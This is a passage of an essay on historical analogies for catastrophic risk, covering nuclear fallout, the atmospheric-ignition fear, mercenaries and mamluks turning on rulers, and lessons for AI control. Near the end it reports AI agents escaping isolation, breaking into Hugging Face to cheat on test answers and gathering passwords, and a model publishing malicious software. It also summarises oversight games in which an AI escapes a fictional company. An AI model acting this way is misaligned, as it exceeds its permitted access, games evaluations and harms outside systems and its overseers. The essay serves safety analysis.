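Some of the harm came from ignorance. Before Bravo, scientists had little experience of fallout from very large explosions on land, and most doctors thought that small doses of radiation were fairly safe. Ignorance became a weaker excuse with time. Reines had warned about tower tests in 1947, and by 1955 Strauss could name the Utah town that the fallout kept hitting.

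Secrecy kept people from protecting themselves or objecting. According to FAS's *Fall-Out* (1955), a newsletter for scientists, the public learned the full extent of Bravo's fallout only in February 1955, almost a year after the test. In Soviet Kazakhstan, doctors secretly studied villagers who lived near the main test site, using a clinic that was supposedly for treating brucellosis, a livestock disease. Secrecy also protected weapons designs in both countries, but warning people about milk probably would not have revealed any secrets.

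Even with better knowledge and more openness, the governments would probably have kept testing. In 1955 the commissioners discussed the danger at length and still thought delay would be worse. They feared falling behind the Soviet Union, and the harm from testing was uncertain, spread over many years, mostly invisible, and borne mainly by people with little influence in Washington. Strauss' worry was partly political. He told his colleagues he had always been afraid of an accident that would set the programme back with the public.

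### The ban of 1963

Public fear eventually became hard to ignore. After the *Lucky Dragon* returned to Japan, tens of millions of people there signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. In St Louis, scientists collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance the body stores in bone much as it does calcium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated.

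The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The next month it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The designers had planned for 100 megatons but replaced some of the uranium with lead, largely to reduce the fallout. The United States soon resumed atmospheric tests as well.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts the outcry over the 1954 Bravo test among the causes. President Kennedy used the danger to children's health to argue for the treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened him and Khrushchev into seeking an agreement, and they hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb.

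The treaty allowed underground tests, which the Americans had already shown they could use to develop weapons. The United States went on to conduct more than 700 of them. A ban on all testing would have hindered the weapons programmes far more, and the two sides could not agree on inspections to enforce one. Fear of fallout therefore helped to end the most harmful way of testing once there was an adequate substitute. France and China did not sign, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

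### Compensation

American victims had little success in court. Servicemen could not sue the government for injuries connected with their service. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn people downwind of the Nevada test site. An appeals court overturned the decision three years later because the law protects the government from lawsuits over its policy choices.

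Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. The law offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind of Nevada and later developed a listed cancer, $75,000 to people who had taken part in atmospheric tests, and $100,000 to uranium workers. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which would usually have been impossible. By the time the programme closed to new claims in June 2024, it had approved more than 40,000 claims worth about $2.6 billion.

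Congress revived the programme in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. Test participants and downwinders can now claim $100,000 until the end of 2027. The law extends coverage to more of the West, to New Mexicans who lived downwind of the Trinity test 80 years earlier, and to people exposed to waste from bomb production in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. These payments are small compared with the cost of the arsenal, and the officials who ordered the tests never had to budget for them.

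### Nyonoksa, 2019

Weapons tests can still endanger the people who carry them out. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five specialists from Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to up to 16 times its normal level. Doctors in Arkhangelsk later said nobody had warned them that the injured men they were treating were contaminated.

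Rosatom said its staff had been testing a radioactive power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. American officials believed the staff had been recovering a Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had lain on the seabed since a failed test. Such a missile carries a small reactor so that it can fly very long distances, but a crash can scatter radioactive material even if the missile has no warhead.

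That November President Putin gave awards to the dead men's families and promised that, whatever happened, Russia would perfect the weapon the men had been working on. In October 2025 he announced that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres.

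## The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 a few American physicists worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea. They feared the reaction might spread around the world, which would have killed everyone, including them.

The bomb project's physicists calculated that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Many later accounts say they put the chance at three in a million, but that figure seems to come from a 1959 magazine article. The project went ahead after the physicists had satisfied themselves that the danger was not real. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a government would do about a weapon that really might destroy the world, and better evidence of how people check such a fear.

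### From Berkeley to Trinity

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse into larger nuclei and release energy. Teller asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium could also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

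Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that Oppenheimer thought igniting the atmosphere was "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton (interview printed in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two met at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan and concluded that the question needed more research. Meanwhile, Bethe said, he worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), Bethe said he had been sceptical "from the first minute".

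At Los Alamos, Teller asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to study in detail whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe recalled that this work had settled the question before the Trinity test of July 1945. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, wrote in 1947 that the air would lose more energy than it gained at any temperature "by a reasonable factor". But the full calculation survives only in LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, so it is hard to say how complete the argument was at the time of the test. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

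The idea was still on people's minds at the Trinity test. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and Time mentions a scientist who offered odds of ten to one. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's overseers, expected, he thought for a moment that the air had ignited. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes comments from the historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down how much concern had remained in 1945. But someone could trust the calculation and still be frightened for a moment, and there is no sign that anyone with authority over the test wanted to stop it for fear of igniting the atmosphere.

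### Why the air does not burn

A nuclear fire could spread through the air only if the reacting air heated the air next to it faster than the heat escaped, which is how fire spreads through a log. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break apart, the pieces fly off with up to 17.7 million electronvolts, about two million times the energy a molecule of natural gas releases when it burns. The pieces hit other nuclei and heat them, which could lead to more fusion. But hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is nearly transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

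The 1946 report defines a "safety factor" as the energy lost as radiation divided by the energy gained from fusion. If the safety factor is 10, the air loses ten units of energy for every unit that fusion adds, and the reaction dies out. If it were below 1, the reaction could spread.

Because they had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came into contact, that every reaction would release the maximum energy, and that the energy would all stay where it was produced. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At 11 billion degrees, they were about a thousand times greater (Yiu, 2020, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

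The physicists were troubled by how quickly the safety factor fell as the air got hotter. Nuclei repel each other electrically, and at higher temperatures they more often collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion, so up to a point the energy gains grow faster than the losses. At a little over 100 billion degrees the safety factor drops to about 1.6, which is a thin margin when an error could mean the end of the world. If fusion at that temperature released energy just 60 per cent faster than the physicists had assumed, the gains would equal the losses.

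But a bomb could not produce such a temperature. Real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees, which is thousands of times too low. An explosion would also have to heat a ball of air with a radius of about 57 metres, because particles would escape from a smaller one before they could keep it hot. This would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even a ball that large would lose more energy as X-rays collided with electrons and carried some of their energy away.

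The physicists had treated the spreading reaction as a simple flat wave and could not entirely exclude a more complicated way of burning. They also pointed out that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock and the radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

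Later work strengthened the argument. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the analysis from first principles. They found better approaches to the problem and reached essentially the same answer. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse, without telling the young experimenters the purpose of the measurements. Nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the true safety factor is higher than the calculated one. For instance, if nuclei fuse a quarter as often as the report assumed, a safety factor of 1.6 becomes 6.4.

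The sea is even harder to ignite than the atmosphere. Ordinary hydrogen fuses only under conditions like those inside the sun, and only about one hydrogen atom in 6,500 is deuterium, which fuses more easily. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the sea would require twenty times as much deuterium as it has and a bomb with a yield of 200 million megatons, four million times that of the largest ever exploded.

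### Three in a million

The public first heard of this fear in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". She also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

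In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as if the wartime scientists had calculated it. Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

The documents support Bethe on the main point. The 1946 calculation compares two rates of energy flow, and no step in it could produce odds of three in a million. Hawkins also described ignition as impossible, and according to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton may have given three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, and Buck may have reported it as a calculated result, but this is a guess.

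Bethe's "impossible" was nevertheless a stronger claim than the 1946 conclusion, which included a recommendation for more work. Later measurements and recalculations justify his confidence better than anything the physicists are known to have had at Trinity.

The figure has also changed as people have repeated it. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, which is ninety times higher.

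The leading scientists knew about Teller's suggestion, which, if right, put everyone at risk, including the people who would decide whether to go ahead. The fear led them to do calculations, but there is no good evidence that it delayed the bomb. Compton's remark about the Nazis suggests that he would have stopped, but he published it more than ten years after the war, when he risked nothing by saying so. Stopping would have been a hard choice in 1942, because the Americans believed they were racing Germany, and a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere.

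A similar fear came up in Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a nuclear chain reaction could get out of control. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star", though Hitler also joked about it. The Germans put little effort into a bomb mainly because their scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

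### When the calculated risk is zero

Even if nature leaves nothing to chance here, the people who say that ignition is impossible might have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific estimate of a risk applies only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance of disaster is:

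P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk the scientists calculated, multiplied by the chance that they are right. The second is the risk if they are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they are wrong.

Suppose a safety report concludes that a disaster is impossible, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the disaster would follow in one in a thousand of those cases. The chance of disaster is then one in a million, even though the calculated risk is zero. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 2,300 expected deaths.

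One mistake in a thousand is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the best journals do. Long arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven had about thirty steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3 per cent. The analysis put the annual risk of destroying the earth below two in a billion, far below that chance of error.

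The Brookhaven argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe without visibly destroying moons or stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had escaped would be around to study the question, so the earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion a year, even lower than the original, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

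Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reason that because no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, not dropping one seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. No argument is ever certain, so some doubt always remains, but independent arguments can shrink it, just as independent safety devices make an accidental detonation less likely.

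The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider producing a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable. But a flawed argument would not necessarily leave the world in much danger, because many mistakes don't change the conclusion.

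The physicists had three partly separate reasons to think a bomb would not ignite the air: the air would lose more energy than it gained even under pessimistic assumptions, no bomb could make it hot enough, and collisions between X-rays and electrons would increase the losses. A mistake in one of these would probably not have been enough for disaster, so even if the 1946 report contained an error, the chance of disaster was probably much less than one in a thousand. It is harder to be so confident about 1945, when the evidence was thinner and the full report did not yet exist.

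### What Ord takes from the case

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) looks to the bomb for guidance on AI and other technologies that could change the world. He credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously when another team might have dismissed it. But wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work, and they had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it. Ord also questions whether a handful of scientists from one country should have decided for everyone that the checking was good enough.

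The report proposes two remedies that would have worked even in secret. One is a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead. The other is a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch and see whether they found the same reasons for thinking it safe. Breit's 1951 recalculation was close to the second remedy, but it came six years after Trinity.

Ord doubts that the physicists managed the risk well enough, because in 1954 Los Alamos badly misjudged the yield of the Castle Bravo test after working on the problem for much longer. By his figures, the yield was three times the prediction. This is a fair warning about overconfidence. An error that large would have eliminated the worst-case margin of 1.6, but it would have made no practical difference at the temperatures a bomb can reach, where the margin was many times larger.

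The report also notes limits to the comparison with AI. The new technologies are not primarily weapons, private companies may lead the work, and the world is not in a total war. Ord recommends treating the bomb's history like a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but is not a map.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark, who had found the gap in the Brookhaven argument, later proposed a similar calculation for AI. He, Engels and two other colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. They tried to estimate how often one proposed method of control would work, in which a trusted but weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They did not measure the Compton constant itself.

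They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard" that tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Then they calculated the chance that a Guard would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher.

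| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another system hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in stages. The first Guard can check a slightly stronger system, which then checks the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of three stages works 80 per cent of the time, all three work only about 51 per cent of the time. The table gives the result for the best number of stages in each game. The debate result is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

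The Guardian reported that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but these games cannot support such a broad conclusion. The models were playing parts the researchers had given them, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The calculation assumes that skill at each game keeps rising in a straight line with general ability and that success at one stage does not affect the next. There is also no particular reason to think a superintelligence would be 400 points ahead of its overseer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and that estimating the Compton constant would require more realistic tests.

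They also consider what happens if people have to pass such a test repeatedly. If each test carries a probability p of losing control permanently, and one takes place every τ years, the chance of still having control after t years is:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a 10 per cent risk once a year, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about six and a half years. With a risk of three in a million a year, that would take about 230,000 years. Testing less often also helps, so the schedule on which companies build and release stronger systems matters as well as the safety of each one. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, but it could fall if overseers learn from earlier successes or rise if systems become more capable.

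The two problems differ most in how large the estimated probabilities are. Engels and colleagues cite estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI that range from negligible to high enough to make it the default outcome. Among them is the 10 to 20 per cent given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people who worry about AI are therefore not asking anyone to act on a minute probability, which is a common complaint about such arguments.

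A mistake in the argument can only make a risk estimate too low if the estimate is almost zero, but it can make a high estimate either too low or too high. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a calculation showing a 90 per cent risk is sound, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 50 per cent. Such mistakes are hard to rule out for AI because nobody has a theory that predicts a system's goals the way nuclear physics predicts the energy released by fusing nitrogen.

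Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant for themselves, and hopes that agreement among several of them would create the political will for international safety rules. But if the companies all relied on the same games and assumptions, they could all be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement would be little better evidence than one careful calculation.

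## Animals, mercenaries and proxies: weapons with purposes of their own

Physicists could calculate whether the air would burn because nitrogen has no aims. Armies have also relied on animals, hired soldiers and slaves, who have aims of their own and have sometimes attacked the side they served.

In many of these cases, unlike those of gas and fallout, the ruler was personally at risk, for example from a mutiny by the palace guard. Rulers generally knew this and kept such forces anyway, with precautions that worked for anywhere from a few years to more than a century.

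### Elephants and bats

In 153 BC the Roman general Nobilior attacked Numantia, a town in northern Spain, with ten elephants from a North African ally. Appian writes in *The Spanish Wars* that the defenders had never seen elephants and fled behind their walls. Then a large stone hit one elephant on the head. It turned on the Romans, its cries set off the others, and the defenders came out and killed about 4,000 men. Appian adds that some people called elephants "the common enemy".

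The Carthaginian general Hasdrubal reportedly introduced a way to kill elephants that began attacking their own side. Each driver carried a blade and a mallet, and if his elephant turned, he hammered the blade in where the head joins the neck. At the river Metaurus in 207 BC, Hasdrubal's ten elephants broke up the Roman front line and then wandered between the two armies. Six died, most of them apparently killed by their drivers. The method limited the damage, but it worked only after an elephant had turned, and only if the driver was still on its back.

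A frightened elephant has a purpose of its own in a limited sense. It wants to escape pain and noise, but it doesn't want its owner to lose. When Hannibal ferried his elephants across the Rhône in 218 BC, some panicked and jumped into the water. Their drivers drowned, but the elephants walked across the riverbed, breathing through their raised trunks.

The American bat bomb of the Second World War depended on an animal's own aims. Lytle Adams, a dentist, designed it in 1942. Each casing held more than a thousand hibernating bats, each carrying a small incendiary on a timer. Aircraft would drop the casings over Japan at dawn, and the bats would roost in the attics and eaves of wooden buildings, where the incendiaries would start fires. In May 1943 some armed bats escaped at an airfield near Carlsbad, New Mexico, settled under a fuel tank and started a fire that destroyed much of the site.

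The bats looked for a dark place to roost, as the designers intended, but an American building suited them as well as a Japanese one. Their urge to roost served the designers only as long as the nearest buildings belonged to the enemy. After the accident, the army handed the project to the navy, which cancelled it in 1944 when it learned that the bomb would not be ready until mid-1945.

### Carthage's unpaid army

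When Carthage lost its first war with Rome in 241 BC, it owed back pay to about 20,000 foreign soldiers returning from Sicily. Gesco, the officer in charge of shipping them to Africa, sent them in small groups so that the government could pay each group and send it home before the next arrived. But the government was short of money and let the men gather in the city, hoping they would settle for less. When they became disorderly, it moved them to the town of Sicca with their families and belongings. They were mostly idle there and spent their time adding up what they were owed.

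Fenton, in *Mercenaries as Laborers*, asks whether the affair began as a labour dispute, and gives a timeline in which the two sides negotiated for months before the violence started. The army marched on Tunis in October and seized Gesco, who had come to pay it, in November. By then Carthage had agreed to pay in full, and the men were also asking for the price of their lost horses and grain.

Money could not satisfy two of the mercenaries' leaders. Spendius was a runaway slave who feared that his Roman master would reclaim him and have him tortured to death. Mathos, a Libyan, expected Carthage to punish him once the foreigners had gone home. About 70,000 Libyans, whom Carthage had taxed heavily, joined the revolt. Carthage won after more than three years, but lost Sardinia to Rome. Most of this story comes from the Greek historian Polybius, who contrasted the mercenaries with civilised people,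 so their demands may have been more reasonable than he suggests.

Carthage hired more mercenaries to help put down the revolt, and continued to use foreign troops in its next war with Rome.

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli used Carthage as a warning against hired troops, which he called "useless and dangerous". He argued that men who fight only for wages will not die for their employer, and that a bad captain will lose the employer's battles while a good one may take his state. He thought troops borrowed from another ruler were even worse. Because they already obey someone else, the ruler who borrows them is ruined if they lose and becomes their captive if they win.

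Machiavelli's remedy was for rulers to arm their own people. Florence had tried this with a militia he helped to organise, but it fled from Spanish professionals at Prato in 1512. Venice hired captains for centuries. It sent civilian officials with them, rewarded long service with pensions and estates, and in 1432 executed a captain it suspected of treachery. Machiavelli explained well why a hired captain is dangerous, but Venice's experience suggests that a rich and watchful employer could often manage the danger.

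### The slave soldiers of Egypt

Other rulers tried to raise soldiers who would be loyal from the start. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from distant peoples, converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry and then freed them. These soldiers were called mamluks, meaning "owned". *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that compares them with AI systems, describes two safeguards that kept mamluk families from building up power over generations. A mamluk's sons could not join the corps, and his land went back to the state when he died.

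In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought about a thousand boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, during an invasion by Louis IX of France. His widow concealed his death, and the mamluks, his slave soldiers, helped to defeat the French and capture their king. The new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, then threatened to purge the mamluks' senior officers, and they killed him on 2 May 1250. Mamluks ruled Egypt for the next 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it.

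Al-Salih had good reason to know the risk. Turkish guards had murdered the caliph in Iraq in 861, and they installed and removed several more over the next decade. But al-Salih feared his own relatives, and he also faced crusaders and Mongols.

*al-Mamluk Takeover* rightly concludes that loyalty at the beginning does not guarantee loyalty later. But the mamluks do seem to have been loyal to al-Salih, who had bought and promoted them. They were not loyal to his dynasty. While he lived, nobody could have told the two kinds of loyalty apart, because both produced the same behaviour. Trainers had the same difficulty with the AI agent that learned to go to a particular spot instead of fetching a coin.

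### Hidden aims and hidden actions

Economists study such relationships as principal–agent problems. A principal, such as an employer or a ruler, delegates work to an agent. According to *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), the problem arises when the two have conflicting interests and one knows things the other does not. The agent may have hidden aims, as Spendius did, or take hidden actions, such as plotting in barracks where the ruler has no informers. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the usual remedies as monitoring the agent and changing its incentives through reward or punishment.

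Both remedies failed with the Wagner Group, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. Its owner, the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, depended on state contracts. Wagner was useful abroad largely because the Kremlin could deny controlling it, and close official supervision would have made the denials harder to believe. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty, since a principal can control an agent only so much before delegating stops being worthwhile.

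The Russian government had strong financial leverage over Prigozhin. President Putin later said the state had paid Wagner's people about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in the year to May 2023. But on 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence.

Suppose a commander values continued service at 40, a successful mutiny at 100 and a failed one at minus 50. Mutiny is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If his employer announces that the force will be disbanded, continued service is worth nothing, and mutiny is worthwhile at any chance above one in three. Any chance of success is enough if the commander expects a purge that would leave him with the same loss of 50, which is roughly the position Turanshah put his officers in.

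On 24 June Wagner seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armoured column towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. Prigozhin said his quarrel was with the military leadership, not with Putin. He turned back the same day under a deal that dropped the charges against him, and died in a plane crash two months later. Many people suspect the Kremlin of killing him. If they are right, his death may deter other commanders from mutiny, but it also gives any who do mutiny less reason to trust an offer of mercy.

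### What rulers tried

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, collects cases of hired power turning on its employer. Among them are Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected the emperors, and the Janissaries, infantry whom the Ottoman sultans raised from Christian boys. These and a few other cases show how the main precautions worked out:

| Precaution | Example | Result |
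|---|---|---|
| Divide the force | Carthage mixed soldiers who spoke different languages | They were slow to combine, but nobody could calm them once they had |
| Divide it and keep the best weapons | After the Indian mutiny of 1857, Britain mixed its Indian troops and kept most artillery in British hands | No army mutiny on that scale in the remaining 90 years of British rule |
| Hold hostages | Carthage had the soldiers' families in the city | It sent them away before the mutiny |
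| Pay well | Roman emperors gave the Praetorians high wages and bonuses | The guard still murdered emperors, and auctioned the throne in AD 193 |
| Cut outside ties | The Ottomans took Janissaries from their families as boys | Disciplined for generations, but they killed a sultan in 1622 |
| Embed loyal officers | French officers have led the Foreign Legion since 1831 | In 1961 French officers took one of its regiments into an attempted coup |
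| Disband the force | Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826 | They never returned, but thousands died |

Carthage never tried the easiest precaution, Gesco's plan to pay the men in small groups and send them home. The plan might have prevented the war, because Spendius and Mathos needed a large, angry army to have any influence.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects failures, so it cannot show how often such forces rebel. The Foreign Legion served France for 130 years before the attempted coup, and most of its regiments did not join it.

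Rulers were often in the most danger when they tried to regain control. The Praetorians killed the emperor Pertinax after he tried to discipline them, and the Janissaries killed Osman II when they believed he meant to replace them. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of militias the government had armed in Darfur, went to war with the regular army in April 2023 during a dispute over merging the two. Mahmud II succeeded against the Janissaries partly because he had first spent years winning over other troops, especially the artillery.

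Giving up a dangerous force could leave a ruler exposed to rivals. Two years after Mahmud destroyed the Janissaries, Russia attacked while his new army was still small and inexperienced, and the Ottomans lost. A ruler who foresaw such a defeat might reasonably prefer to live with the risk of mutiny. Some rulers also kept such forces because hired soldiers could be cheaper than a standing army, or because they trusted foreigners more than their own nobles. After the Wagner mutiny, Russia moved many of the group's fighters into units under the defence ministry and continued to operate in Africa through one of these, the Africa Corps.

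### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Several writers treat AI as a principal–agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the idea to systems whose designers have defined their objectives badly or incompletely. *al-Mamluk Takeover* argues that to take power, the mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and act together in a crisis, and did not need superintelligence.

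However, the mamluks lived on taxes from Egyptian farmers and merchants, so they had good reason to keep both alive and working. The essay calls their takeover an improvement for civilisation, because they stopped the Mongols and made Cairo rich. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories might not need people in this way.

Rulers could also usually guess what would tempt or frighten a soldier. *Of Models and Tin Men* proposes managing AI in a similar way, by reducing what it can hide and giving it outside incentives rather than building in a single set of goals. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* points out that this requires knowing what motivates the system, or assuming that it responds to incentives as people do, and that an AI system that deceives its principal can also defeat monitoring. Incentives might work well with a system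 that has modest abilities and familiar aims, but they are a weak safeguard against one that can take what its owner is offering.

Human mutineers were also no cleverer than their employers. Carthage survived because it found a better general, Hamilcar Barca, and because a Numidian chief changed sides and brought him 2,000 men. An employer could not expect to recover this way if its opponent could out-plan every available general.

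AI developers are in some ways better placed than the sultans. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) contrasts motivating a person who already has goals with creating an AI agent's goals from scratch, though it argues that the two tasks are more alike than they seem, since parents and military leaders also try to shape what people want. Developers can also test copies of a system in thousands of staged crises before they rely on it, whereas al-Salih had no way to find out what his mamluks would do after his death. Such tests would be a great advantage if the system could not distinguish staged crises from real ones.

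## What changes when the danger comes from an AI's own goals

Gas, germs and fallout harm people without pursuing a goal. A misaligned AI system would pursue an outcome its builder did not intend, and it could try to get around safeguards that stood in its way. Some lessons from earlier weapons are therefore less reliable when applied to AI. But AI developers can retrain a system to change its behaviour, an advantage that users of gas did not have once they had released it.

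### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several AI models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, copies of a model that act by themselves, reached the internet although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test questions. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

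Most of the agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already found their answer by cheating, but thought the marking program would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although the program made no such check.

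This behaviour is more like telephone staff hanging up on difficult customers than like a mutiny. But some agents drifted from their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the copying of private data.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

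Anthropic at first said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also called the model reckless, but found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

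These incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes do serious harm nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that models have lasting goals that conflict with their makers'. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days spent on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face case. The Decoder reports that METR, the testing organisation that ran the investigation, thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months.

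### When one cause defeats every barrier

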